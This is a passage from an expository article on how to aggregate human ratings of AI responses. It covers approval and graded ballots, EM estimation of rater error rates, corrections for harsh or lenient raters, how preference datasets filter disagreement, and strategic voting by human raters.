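| A and C | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 |
| A and D | 1/3 × 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/36 |
| B and C | 1 × 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| B and D | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/48 |
| C and D | 1/2 × 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/48 |

Either member of a pair is equally likely to be the better one, so we split each pair's product equally between its two members. After rescaling, the probability of being best is 30% each for B and C, 27.5% for A and 12.5% for D. A falls behind because each of its approvals came with a different partner, while two raters approved B and C together. A plain count of approvals ignores which responses shared a ballot. B stays ahead of A whatever the choice of φ, because B's likelihood exceeds A's by a positive multiple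 of (1 − φ)²(1 + 2φ).

The footrule also has a counterexample, with six ballots and five responses. But the Cayley and Hamming distances imply an odd pattern of errors for people who can judge quality at all. Under both, a rater who fails to put the best response first is as likely to put the worst one there as the second best. Exchanging the best and worst of four responses gives a Cayley distance of 1, compared with a Kendall tau distance of 5. The Kendall tau result is therefore probably the better guide for responses that differ by degrees.

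Even under the other distances, the plain count is seldom far wrong. In the five-ballot example, the most likely responses are among the approval winners, so the maximum likelihood rule only breaks a tie. Procaccia and Shah prove that the most likely responses are always among the approval winners when noise is very high, and also when it is very low, except under maximum displacement. They conjecture that the same holds at every noise level for the footrule, Cayley and Hamming distances. A single-choice ballot names only one response, so the plain count loses no information about which responses were chosen together, and it is optimal under any noise model that treats all responses alike and makes the best response the most likely first choice.

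Procaccia and Shah also measured the loss on two existing datasets. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had ranked either four images by their number of dots (Dots) or four positions of a sliding-tile puzzle by their distance from the solution (Puzzle). Each dataset had four levels of difficulty, with 40 profiles of about 20 votes at each level. Procaccia and Shah kept the top two from each ranking as a 2-approval ballot. They used 90% of the profiles to learn how often each pair of true positions appeared on a ballot, then applied the resulting maximum likelihood rule to the rest. Across 1,000 random splits, the learned rule was generally more accurate than counting approvals, but by at most 4.5%.

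That is a small gain for a rule that needs training data with known answers. The developer must learn six probabilities with four responses and two approvals, but 120 with ten responses and three approvals. The experiment compares two ways of counting the same approval ballots, so it provides no evidence on whether approval ballots recover the truth better than single-choice ballots do. The researchers also derived all the approval ballots from rankings instead of having workers fill them in.

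### Giving short ballots more weight

If raters may approve as many options as they like, the number they approve can indicate how much they know. A rater asked to identify a spoken language will probably mark one option if they recognise it, but may mark most of them if they have no idea. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, use the number of approvals to weight ballots without knowing anything else about the raters.

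Their main model gives each rater a reliability p. She approves the correct option with probability p and leaves out each wrong option with the same probability p, independently. With m options, the expected number of approvals is

p + (m − 1)(1 − p) = (m − 1) − (m − 2)p.

Replacing the expected number with the number she actually approved, and solving for p, gives the estimate

p = (m − 1 − size) / (m − 2).

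The weight comes from comparing likelihoods. If option A is correct and the rater approved it, she made size − 1 errors, all wrong options that she marked. If A is correct and she left it out, she made size + 1 errors. Each error multiplies the probability of her ballot by (1 − p)/p, so her approval raises A's likelihood by a factor of (p/(1 − p))². The logarithm of this factor is 2 ln(p/(1 − p)). Dropping the 2, which is the same for every rater, leaves a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). The option with the largest total weight wins.

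Allouche and colleagues also consider a model in which a ballot becomes less likely as its Jaccard distance (a measure of how little two sets overlap) from the truth grows. In this model, a ballot's weight is 1 divided by the number of options marked, as if each rater split one vote equally among them. The table gives both weights for six options.

| Options approved | Estimated p | Weight ln(p/(1 − p)) | Weight 1/size |
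|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | infinite before capping | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.00 | minus infinity before capping | 0.20 |

The researchers cap p just below 1 and just above 0 to avoid infinite weights. If the upper cap is 0.99, a ballot with one mark has a weight of 4.60 and counts for more than four ballots with two marks each. If it is 0.9, the weight is 2.20 and the ballot counts for only two of them. As the cap approaches 1, the ballots with one or five marks decide the result, and the others do little more than break ties. At the opposite extreme, plain approval weights all ballots equally, which is optimal in this model if all raters share the same p above one half.

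The negative weights follow from the assumption that raters are equally prone to approving a wrong option and omitting the right one. Under that assumption, a rater who marks four of six options has her approvals counted against the options she marked, even though ruling out two should help a little if she had reasons for it. *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (2022), a later paper by the same researchers, separates the two rates. If a rater approves a correct option with probability p and a wrong one with probability q, her weight is ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))], which is positive whenever p exceeds q. A cautious rater with p = 0.95 and q = 0.6 will mark about four of six options on average. Her weight is 2.54, while the earlier formula, doubled to put it on the same scale, gives −2.20. A single ballot isn't enough to estimate both rates, so this method needs each rater's answers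 to several questions. In the earlier experiments, though, the negative weights seem to have helped, since accuracy fell when the researchers required p to be above one half.

Those experiments used approval ballots that Shah and colleagues had collected for their work on payment rules. Raters chose from six options to identify animals in 16 images and textures in another 16, and from eight options to identify the language of 25 pieces of text. Allouche and colleagues first checked whether ballots with fewer marks were more reliable. They grouped ballots by the number of options marked, then divided the share of ballots in each group that included the correct answer by that number. This gives the chance that a randomly chosen mark is correct, which fell as the number of marks rose in all three tasks.

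The fall justifies giving more weight to a mark on a short ballot, but it doesn't show that raters who cast short ballots know more. Suppose every rater thinks, accurately, that an animal is a cheetah with probability 60%, a leopard with 30% and something else with 10%. Raters who mark only the most likely option are right 60% of the time. Raters who mark the top two include the right answer 90% of the time, so each mark is right 45% of the time on average. Accuracy per mark falls from 60% to 45% even though the raters know the same amount and differ only in how sure they want to be of including the right answer.

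The 1/size rule was slightly more accurate than plain approval in all three tasks, mainly with few raters. The rule based on estimated p was clearly more accurate than plain approval on animals and languages, especially with more raters. On textures it did not beat plain approval, and the two had similar accuracy as the number of raters grew. Allouche and colleagues suggest that the estimate of p may have been poor because it rests on one ballot. Plain approval is therefore hard to improve on reliably, though the 1/size weighting seems a low-risk change when only a few raters see each item.

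They name two conditions under which their methods may fail. Raters may be dishonest, since someone who knows nothing can mark a single option and receive the highest weight. Or a large group of non-experts may be confident and wrong while the experts are unsure. In an example with six options, three experts each mark the correct answer and a different second option, while one novice marks a single wrong answer. The correct answer wins by 3 to 1 under plain approval and by 1.5 to 1 under the 1/size rule. But with p capped at 0.99, the novice's answer wins by 4.60 to 3.30.

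Giving short ballots more weight has a further limit when raters judge AI outputs. On a question of fact, a short ballot may mean that the rater knows the answer. But if an approval means "this is acceptable to me", a short ballot may only mean that the rater has high standards, and the extra weight would favour strict raters over lenient ones for no statistical reason. Real ratings can mix judgements of fact with judgements of acceptability. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026) applies the error view to residents' votes on public projects and assumes that everyone shares the same true values. It leaves for future work the case where people want different things and are also unsure of the facts.

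### More than one correct answer

When several responses to a prompt are correct, a single choice loses information that an approval ballot keeps. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes another remedy for yes-or-no questions, which is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when they find both answers reasonable.

*Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* gives a rule for finding all the correct options. If each option is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand and any number can be right, Allouche and colleagues accept each option whose approvals have a total weight above the sum of ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] over all raters, where p and q are a rater's probabilities of approving a correct option and a wrong one. In their example, ten raters each approve correct options 70% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. The threshold is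 6.93 and each approval has a weight of 1.25, so an option needs six approvals. If the raters approved correct options 90% of the time and wrong ones 60% of the time, it would need eight. With raters this generous, accepting every option that a majority approves would let through too many wrong answers.

### Approval against single choice

The Mallows model allows a direct comparison of approval and single-choice ballots, at least when every rater must approve the same number of responses. A ballot helps to tell the best two responses apart only if it marks exactly one of them. In the three-response example above, 86% of single-choice ballots do so, but only 43% of ballots with two approvals. With either type of ballot, the raters who mark exactly one of the two favour the better response by two to one. A developer would therefore need about twice as many raters with two approvals as with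 a single choice to tell the two responses apart equally well.

With more responses and more noise, approval ballots can work better than single-choice ballots. With ten responses and φ = 0.9, only 29% of single-choice ballots distinguish the best response from the second best, because most raters choose a different response. If each rater approves four responses, 56% of ballots distinguish the two, and about half as many raters are needed to separate them. This agrees with the usual argument for k-approval, which Procaccia and Shah repeat, that it helps raters who cannot pinpoint the best response but can tell that it is near the top.

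No fixed number of approvals is best for every comparison. In an example from *Who is in Your Top Three?* (2019), one number separates the winner well from one rival and a different number separates it well from a second, so asking some voters for each number works better than using either number alone. For the harder task of recovering a whole ranking, Allouche and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Ioannis Caragiannis and Evi Micha that the number of ballots needed grows exponentially if everyone approves the same number of alternatives, but only polynomially if that number varies at random.

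The most optimistic comparison for approval comes from a simulation. In *Candidate labeling for crowd learning*, Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez (2018) had simulated raters give one label or several, and counted the longer ballots with the 1/size rule. They based each item's difficulty on a classifier's predictions on real datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, four raters giving one label each had an error rate of 37%. When the raters could give up to three labels and were moderately hesitant, the rate was 22%, about the same as for eight raters giving one label each. In wholly artificial tests, five raters giving several labels sometimes did as well as 15 or 20 giving one.

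However, the simulation is unfair to single choice. Each simulated rater has a probability for every label, and when she may give only one, she draws it at random according to those probabilities. A rater who thinks a digit is a 3 with probability 60% therefore gives another answer 40% of the time, while a real person would presumably say 3. Drawing several labels partly corrects this artificial error. The problem is clearest for the most hesitant raters, whose probabilities stay close to the classifier's. If they chose their most probable label, they should seldom be wrong except on the digits the classifier got wrong, which were about 6% of the total. But in the simulation, four of them giving one label each had an error rate of 37%.

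Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues planned a test in which real workers would name dog breeds. They also cite earlier evidence that people answer faster with checkboxes than when they must pick one option, so approval ballots need not cost more. But as of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have given approval ballots to one group of raters and single-choice ballots to another, at the same cost, and compared how often the combined answers are correct.

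Shah and colleagues randomly assigned more than 200 workers in each of their three tasks to approval or single-choice interfaces, but left the accuracy of combined answers to future work. Even if they had measured it, their data would not cleanly show the effect of the ballot, because the two interfaces also used different payment rules.

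## Correcting for unreliable raters and uneven use of the scale

Allouche and colleagues inferred a rater's reliability from the length of a single ballot. A developer who has one rater's answers to hundreds of items can estimate reliability better by comparing them with other raters' answers to the same items. The comparison also identifies careful raters who use the scale differently, for instance by giving low grades to everything, and who need a different correction from careless raters.

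### Estimating each rater's error rates

The standard method for estimating reliability began in medicine. Several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different answers, with no way of checking who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates anyway. As Passonneau and Carpenter explain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, the model's unknowns are the prevalence of each answer (the share of items for which it is true) and each rater's error rates (how likely she is to give each possible answer when a particular answer is true).

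The developer estimates both by alternating between two calculations, a procedure called expectation–maximisation, or EM.

1. Start with a provisional probability for every possible answer to every item, such as the share of raters who gave it.
2. In the maximisation step, estimate the error rates as if those probabilities were correct. A rater's rate of answering B when A is true is the total probability of A over the items where she answered B, divided by the total probability of A over all the items she answered. The prevalence of A is its average probability over all items.
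3. In the expectation step, recalculate the probability of each answer to each item. For answer A, multiply its prevalence by the probability that each rater would have answered as she did if A were true. Then rescale so that the probabilities of all the answers sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose A and B are equally likely beforehand. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 answers A, and two raters with accuracies of 0.6 answer B. Equal counting gives B by two to one. The expectation step compares

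A: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
B: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

and gives A a probability of 0.144/0.180, or 0.8. It would take six raters with an accuracy of 0.6 to outweigh the first one. In the next maximisation step, this item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others. Prevalence matters too. If A were true of only 20% of such items, the two products would be equal after weighting, and the probability of A would drop to 0.5.

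The accuracies come from how often the raters agree. The table shows what to expect from these three raters on 1,000 questions.

| Pattern of answers | Questions | Chance that rater 1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 340 | 95% |
| Rater 1 differs from the other two | 180 | 80% |
| Rater 2 differs from the other two | 240 | 90% |
| Rater 3 differs from the other two | 240 | 90% |

Rater 1 agrees with each of the others on 58% of questions, while raters 2 and 3 agree with each other on only 52%. If each rater is equally accurate whichever answer is true, these three agreement rates determine the three accuracies. If *a* is twice a rater's accuracy minus one, then twice the agreement rate of any two raters minus one equals the product of their *a*'s. This product is 0.16 for the pairs that include rater 1 and 0.04 for the other pair. So *a*² for rater 1 is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64,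 which means her *a* is 0.8 and her accuracy is 0.9. The majority answer is right on 79% of the questions, while the model's answer, which always matches rater 1's, is right on 90%.

EM takes many rounds to reach these values, and Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure". If it starts from the majority vote, its first estimates are 0.82 for rater 1 and 0.76 for the others, who look better than they are because they help form the majority they are scored against. After eight rounds the estimates are still only about 0.78 and 0.64.

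Two raters give only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine both of their accuracies. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* recommends three observers for this reason. Even with three, accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, so the developer has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance. Estimating the rates also takes plenty of data. On 100 shared items, the standard error of an agreement rate is about five points, nearly as large as the gap between 58% and 52%.

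Items with known answers can make up for having few raters. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to just two raters, both language models, and used 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting values.

A rater's error rates should be estimated separately for each true answer because overall accuracy can mislead. If 90% of responses are acceptable, a rater who marks 90% of them acceptable at random is right 82% of the time. But she is as likely to mark a bad response acceptable as a good one, so her marks cancel out of the expectation step, as Passonneau and Carpenter point out.

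The method's main assumption, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states, is that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. If raters 2 and 3 both favour longer responses, they will often agree, and the method will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Difficult items also cause shared errors. GLAD, a successor that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, therefore gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). On a very hard item, β is near zero and even an able rater is close to guessing, so a mistake there hardly lowers her estimated ability.

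Chat users share no items at all, since each sees responses to her own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get round this by taking the two responses from two different language models. If people on average prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

A fully attentive user picks the stronger model with probability μ, and a user who clicks at random picks it half the time. A user who picks it 60% of the time could therefore be fully attentive with μ at 0.6 or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. To separate these cases, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for all users and that the developer knows it, perhaps from a few dozen expert labels. Their filter also can't distinguish inattention from unusual taste, so it treats a user who carefully chooses the weaker model's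 shorter answers half the time the same as one who clicks at random.

### Approval marks and unordered grades

An approval ballot on four responses can take 16 forms. If a developer treated each form as a separate answer, the model would need 60 error rates per rater, 15 for each response that might be the correct one. It is simpler to treat each response as its own yes-or-no question. The developer can then use the two-answer version of the algorithm, which *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out for language models that act as judges. This version needs only two rates per rater, p for approving correct responses and q for approving wrong ones, which are the same rates as in Allouche and colleagues' rule for several correct answers.

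Expectation-maximization (EM) can estimate how often a rater approves correct responses (p) and incorrect ones (q) without known answers. For a cautious rater with p = 0.95 and q = 0.6, an approval multiplies the odds that a response is correct by only about 1.6, while withholding approval divides them by 8. If exactly one of the four responses can be correct, the developer should use the same rates to compare the four possibilities directly, because evidence for one response is then evidence against the others.

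Grades are harder to model. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that Dawid and Skene's model treats K grades as K unrelated categories, which means K(K − 1) free error rates per rater. On a 1–7 scale that is 42, too many to estimate from a rater who has graded 100 responses. The model also ignores the order of the grades, so nothing in it makes a rater who gives a 5 to a response worth 6 more likely to give it a 4 than a 1. A developer who assumes that raters differ mainly in how harsh they are has far fewer numbers to estimate.

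### Harsh and lenient raters

Suppose a lenient rater adds 1 to every grade and a harsh rater subtracts 1. If the lenient rater grades a response worth 3.0 and the harsh rater grades one worth 3.5, the recorded grades are 4.0 and 2.5, so the worse response is 1.5 points ahead.

Pairwise choices avoid this problem because the same person judges both responses. The lenient rater would rate the two responses 4.0 and 4.5, and the harsh rater would rate them 2.0 and 2.5, but both would choose the better one. Pairwise choices also work for raters who stretch or compress the scale, as long as they keep the order.

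Uneven use of the scale returns if raters also record how strongly they prefer a response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which raters had six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. The combined preferences for general, science and coding prompts, from one vendor's raters, cluster around "better" on either side, while those for multilingual prompts, from a second vendor's raters, cluster around no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

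With graded ballots, a developer can correct for harshness if raters grade some of the same responses. Suppose both raters also grade a third response, and the lenient one gives it 5.0 while the harsh one gives it 3.0. The two-point gap is the difference in their severity. Subtracting it from the lenient rater's other grade turns 4.0 into 2.0, which correctly puts the response worth 3.5 half a point ahead. Without a shared response, the developer cannot tell a harsh rater from a fair one who happened to get bad responses.

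*Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of how teams develop ideas with AI, had the same four raters score all 148 submissions, so differences in their severity cancelled in comparisons between teams. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Krippendorff's α, a common measure of agreement, was close to zero because it counts differences in severity as disagreement. But the raters agreed moderately about which teams were better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 between their scores for the teams.

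With approval ballots, a rater's severity still affects the result because it sets their threshold for approval, which the ballot doesn't record. Suppose both raters approve any response they would rate 3 or higher. The lenient one then approves everything worth 2.0 or more, and the harsh one approves only responses worth 4.0 or more. If the lenient rater sees the response worth 3.0 and the harsh rater sees the one worth 3.5, only the worse response gets an approval. If both raters see both responses, the lenient one approves both and the harsh one approves neither, so the responses tie even though each rater knows which is better.

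The ballots contain no grades, so the developer has nothing to subtract. The developer can still use shared items to see how much more often one rater approves responses than another. But a rater who approves everything shows only that her threshold lies below the worst response she saw.

Psychometricians, who study measurement in tests and surveys, correct both kinds of ballot with the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give it as

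log(P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ.

Here θ is the quality of the response, δ the difficulty of the criterion (accuracy may be harder to score well on than fluency), ρ the rater's severity and τ the height of the step from grade k − 1 to grade k. If a rater of average severity is equally likely to give a response a 4 or a 5, a rater whose ρ is one unit higher chooses the 5 over the 4 27% of the time, and a rater whose ρ is one unit lower does so 73% of the time. With just two grades, the formula describes an approval mark. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also let τ vary by rater, which accounts for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

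Whether these corrections are possible depends on the design of the data. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has labels from 11,143 people on 50,070 comments, far too many for everyone to rate them all. According to *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), its scale relies on 70 reference comments, each rated by more than 200 people. The model can also show that a scale doesn't work. The corpus's creators merged five grades for incitement to genocide into two because people had not used the five as ordered steps. Raters can agree well even when a scale doesn't work. When Sachdeva and Boudol gave the original scales to nine language models, the models agreed well about violence (α = 0.758), but their grades for violence did not form ordered steps either.

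The practical effect of correction is less certain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected in 2020, in which 15 people graded news summaries from 19 sources on four 7-point scales. On raw averages, the best language model was one trained without human feedback. After correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both it and the human-written summaries. The researchers conclude that lenient raters had inflated some systems' scores. But most raters graded all 19 summaries of any article they saw, so differences in overall severity should largely have cancelled out. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model for each source, and scores from separate models need not share a zero point. They call the work a proof of concept, and the new ranking may partly reflect the method.

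Severity models also treat harshness as a stable trait. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) objects that a rater's harshness may vary between subjects and change as she works through a batch. Correcting for severity also does not address carelessness. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) notes that the basic model assumes all raters are competent, and describes an alternative, the hierarchical rater model, which adds a parameter for how well each rater tells good work from bad.

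### How preference datasets combine several raters

All these corrections require knowing who gave each rating, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that preference datasets do not reliably include rater IDs. They also require different raters to rate the same items, which is rare when a vendor spreads the work over a large workforce. The makers of preference datasets usually apply simpler rules. The most common, according to Zhang and colleagues, is to take the majority label.

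In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) drew on about 1,000 raters, who rarely graded the same items, and had at least three of them grade each response. If the helpfulness grades differed by more than two points, two more people graded the response. The researchers then kept the three grades closest to one another and dropped the sample if even those differed by more than two points, which happened to about 10% of samples. They also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. The dataset excludes roughly half of all annotations.

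Suppose the first three raters give a response 1, 4 and 4, and the two extra raters give it 1 and 4. The rule keeps only the three 4s, so the grades look unanimous even though two of the five raters found the response useless.

A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), applies the same idea to pairwise preferences on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers averaged the three closest preferences and rounded the result. They discarded 10% of tasks because the three were too far apart and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 in the raw preferences to 0.843 after the first cut and 0.878 after the second, measured by a version of Cohen's κ where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

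Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that removing outliers improves agreement, but the rule guarantees an improvement because it keeps the ratings that agree most. If five raters each chose between two grades by tossing a coin, at least three would always match, so keeping the closest three would produce perfect agreement from random ratings. The figure of 0.878 therefore reflects the filter as well as the raters, and 0.489 is the better measure of how much the raters agreed.

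HelpSteer3-Preference uses nearly the same rule on a larger scale, with 40,476 samples and over 6,400 raters. It reports a κ of 0.890, to which the same caution applies. It differs in that it drops a whole sample if a single rater marks both responses as invalid, and it keeps the pairs that averaged zero in the published data, though Wang and colleagues left them out of training.

The performance of reward models trained on the data is better evidence for careful collection. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the higher score to the response that the test's makers marked as better. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, while the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per response, scored 66.1%. HelpSteer2 also had better responses and clearer guidelines, so the share of the gain due to extra raters and filtering is unknown. RewardBench also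 treats every pair as having one right answer, so it can't measure what a developer loses by discarding disagreement.

Some developers now have people check labels instead of collecting repeated ratings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes using human-verified labels to guide language models that annotate the rest of the data.

### Keeping the disagreement

Every method so far treats disagreement with other raters as error. This can give perverse results when raters have conflicting tastes. Suppose 70 raters always prefer the concise response and 30 always prefer the detailed one. Dawid and Skene's model fits these data perfectly by giving the 70 an accuracy of 100% and the 30 an accuracy of zero. It then counts every vote from the 30 as further evidence for the concise response, whereas it would ignore their votes if they had answered at random.

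The simplest alternative is to train on soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each response. If a share s of them prefers A, the loss is

−s log P(A over B) − (1 − s) log P(B over A),

which is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the raters, so the best score difference reflects how they split. With the majority label alone, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes a divided pair as far apart as a unanimous one. (Taking the majority first also changes the voting rule that the loss implicitly applies.)

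Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority labels with others trained on every rater's label, which amounts to using soft labels. Training on every label lowered the average predicted probability of the preferred response from 79% to 67% on MultiPref pairs where the raters agreed, but both kinds of model still treated divided pairs much like agreed ones. This is partly because a single score per response can't distinguish a pair that splits the raters from a pair they all find equal. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a distribution of scores for each response. These models were better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

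A developer can learn the proportions used in soft labels even with only one rater per item. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) set up two ways of dividing 50,000 labels, with either 10 on each of 5,000 prompts or one on each of 50,000. The second relies on a scoring rule that gives the lowest average penalty for predicting the true share across many similar prompts. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the predicted probability and the label (1 or 0), a judge model that predicts 0.7 when 70% of people prefer A has an average penalty of 0.21, against 0.30 for one that predicts 1. The labels in this experiment came from a language model, however, and with one label per prompt, a developer cannot directly check whether people disagree about any particular prompt.

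Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, also used a language model in place of extra raters. They had it judge each training pair ten times and computed a margin m = |2s − 1|, where s is the share of judgments favoring one of the two responses. The margin is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous one. The reward model's score difference had to be larger by m to give the same loss as before, so training pushed the scores of unanimous pairs further apart than those of divided ones. To test the reward model, they asked three people to estimate how many out of ten others would prefer each response in 150 pairs. For prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. For prompts with one correct answer it barely changed (0.802 to 0.799), and on pairs from WebGPT, a dataset of answers written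 with the help of web search, it fell from 0.677 to 0.637. Each dataset supplied only 25 pairs, so chance could explain changes of this size. The test also relied on guesses about other people's preferences rather than their actual choices.

A developer who wants to know which raters disagree, and not only how many, needs a model that groups them. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes one for yes-or-no judgements of whether a text is racist. It sorts raters into clusters, gives each cluster its own scale of how racist the texts are, and gives each rater a threshold for saying yes. In principle, this separates a strict rater, who shares a cluster's scale but has a low threshold, from one who has a different idea of racism. Each text then has one score per cluster, and the developer must still decide which score, or what mixture of them, the reward model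 should predict.

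## How a rater with a stake in the result fills in each ballot

Harsh, lenient and careless raters all try to report what they think, but a rater who cares which response wins may not. A user might want a chatbot to share her politics, for example, or an employee might want his company's model to top a public leaderboard. (Raters who care only about being paid have different incentives, which depend on the payment rule.) We can use theory to work out what each ballot gives voters a reason to do, but we need data to learn how often real voters misreport.

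### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that, when at least three alternatives can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, where one voter's favourite always wins. Their theorem covers rules that choose a winner from rankings without using chance and that accept any ranking from each voter.

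Approval and graded ballots fall outside Arrow's theorem, but they still have this problem. Gibbard also proved a wider result that covers any procedure in which people's ballots together determine the outcome. If there are three or more possible outcomes and no dictator, somebody can have preferences for which no single ballot is best whatever the others do, so she has to guess how they will vote. This need not involve lying, since several approval ballots can honestly describe the same preferences.

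Majority vote is strategyproof when there are only two alternatives, because voting for the response a rater likes less can only help that response. With more alternatives, a rule that uses chance can also be strategyproof. Gibbard showed in 1978 that such a rule must be a lottery over rules that either let one voter decide or allow only two alternatives to win. The simplest example is random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and picks her favourite. In the 100-rater profile from earlier, it would choose A 40% of the time, C 35% and B 25%. The winner's expected mean grade would be 2.46, compared with 3.50 if B always won.

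The theorems don't show how often a rater could gain by misreporting, or whether she would know enough about the other ballots to do it.

### Deserting a favourite under plurality

The profile again has three groups of raters.

| Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (A's supporters) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 35 (C's supporters) | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 25 (B's supporters) | 0 | 5 | 2 |

If every rater votes for her favourite, A wins with 40 votes, and the other 60 raters get the response they graded 0. A supporter of B who expects B to come last should therefore vote for C. If six of them do, C beats A by 41 to 40. C's supporters could instead switch to B, and 16 of them would be enough for B to win.

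The two groups have to agree on which one deserts, and raters who work separately can't do that. If both desert, B has 35 votes, C has 25 and A still wins. Desertion also makes the ballots misleading as data. If all of B's supporters vote for C, a developer would conclude that nobody likes B best, although B is the Condorcet winner.

### Moving the threshold under approval

Adding an approval for a response can change the winner only to that response. A rater should therefore always approve her favourite and never approve the response she likes least. If she considers each response either good or bad, with no preferences within each group, she should approve all the good ones and none of the bad ones, because approving a good response can't make the result worse for her and approving a bad one can't improve it. Approval is therefore strategyproof for such raters.

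A rater who sees three levels has to decide what to do about the middle one. For one of A's supporters, approving B helps if B then wins instead of C, but hurts if B wins instead of A. If we treat her grades as benefits, she gains three points in the first case and loses two in the second. She should approve B if

3 × P(her approval decides between B and C) > 2 × P(her approval decides between B and A).

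She should withhold approval only if she thinks the contest between A and B is at least one and a half times as likely to be that close. Both ballots are sincere, because in neither case does she approve a response while leaving out one she prefers. With four or more responses, an insincere ballot can also make sense. If she expects close contests between her first and second choices and between her third and fourth, she may do best to approve only the first and third.

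FairVote, an American organisation that campaigns for instant runoff voting, objects that a voter who approves her second choice as well as her first can make her first choice lose. It considers this a serious flaw in public elections, but accepts that approval voting can be useful in surveys where honest answers are likely. Much paid annotation is more like such a survey than an election, because the raters have little reason to care which response wins.

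### Pushing grades to the extremes

Under the mean rule, each extra point a rater gives B adds the same amount to its total. With many raters, the chance that her grade makes B win is roughly proportional to the points she gives. If she gains by raising B from 3 to 4, she gains more by raising it to 5. Likewise, if she gains by lowering B to 2, she gains more by lowering it to 0. Her best graded ballot therefore usually contains only 0s and 5s, which effectively makes it an approval ballot.

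The next table shows the results when A's supporters, C's supporters or both give B the lowest possible mark (a 0 on a graded ballot or no approval on an approval ballot). The approval threshold is otherwise 3. Each cell lists the results for A, B and C in that order.

| Who gives B the lowest mark | Means | Medians | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.00, 3.50, 2.25 | 0, 3, 2 | 40, 100, 35 |
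| A's 40 supporters | 2.00, 2.30, 2.25 | 0, 3, 2 | 40, 60, 35 |
| C's 35 supporters | 2.00, 2.45, 2.25 | 0, 3, 2 | 40, 65, 35 |
| Both groups | 2.00, 1.25, 2.25 | 0, 0, 2 | 40, 25, 35 |

B wins under all three rules if only one group exaggerates. If both groups exaggerate, C wins on the mean and the median, while A wins on approval. The winners differ because B's supporters gave C a 2, which raises C's mean and median but is too low to count as an approval.

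One group therefore always gets the response it likes least. Under the mean and the median, that group is A's supporters. They can never gain by giving B a 0 in this profile, because B still wins if C's supporters are honest, and C wins if they aren't. A's supporters would do better to exaggerate upward and give B a 5, which makes its mean 3.25 even if all of C's supporters give it a 0. Under approval, C's supporters lose by withholding support from B.

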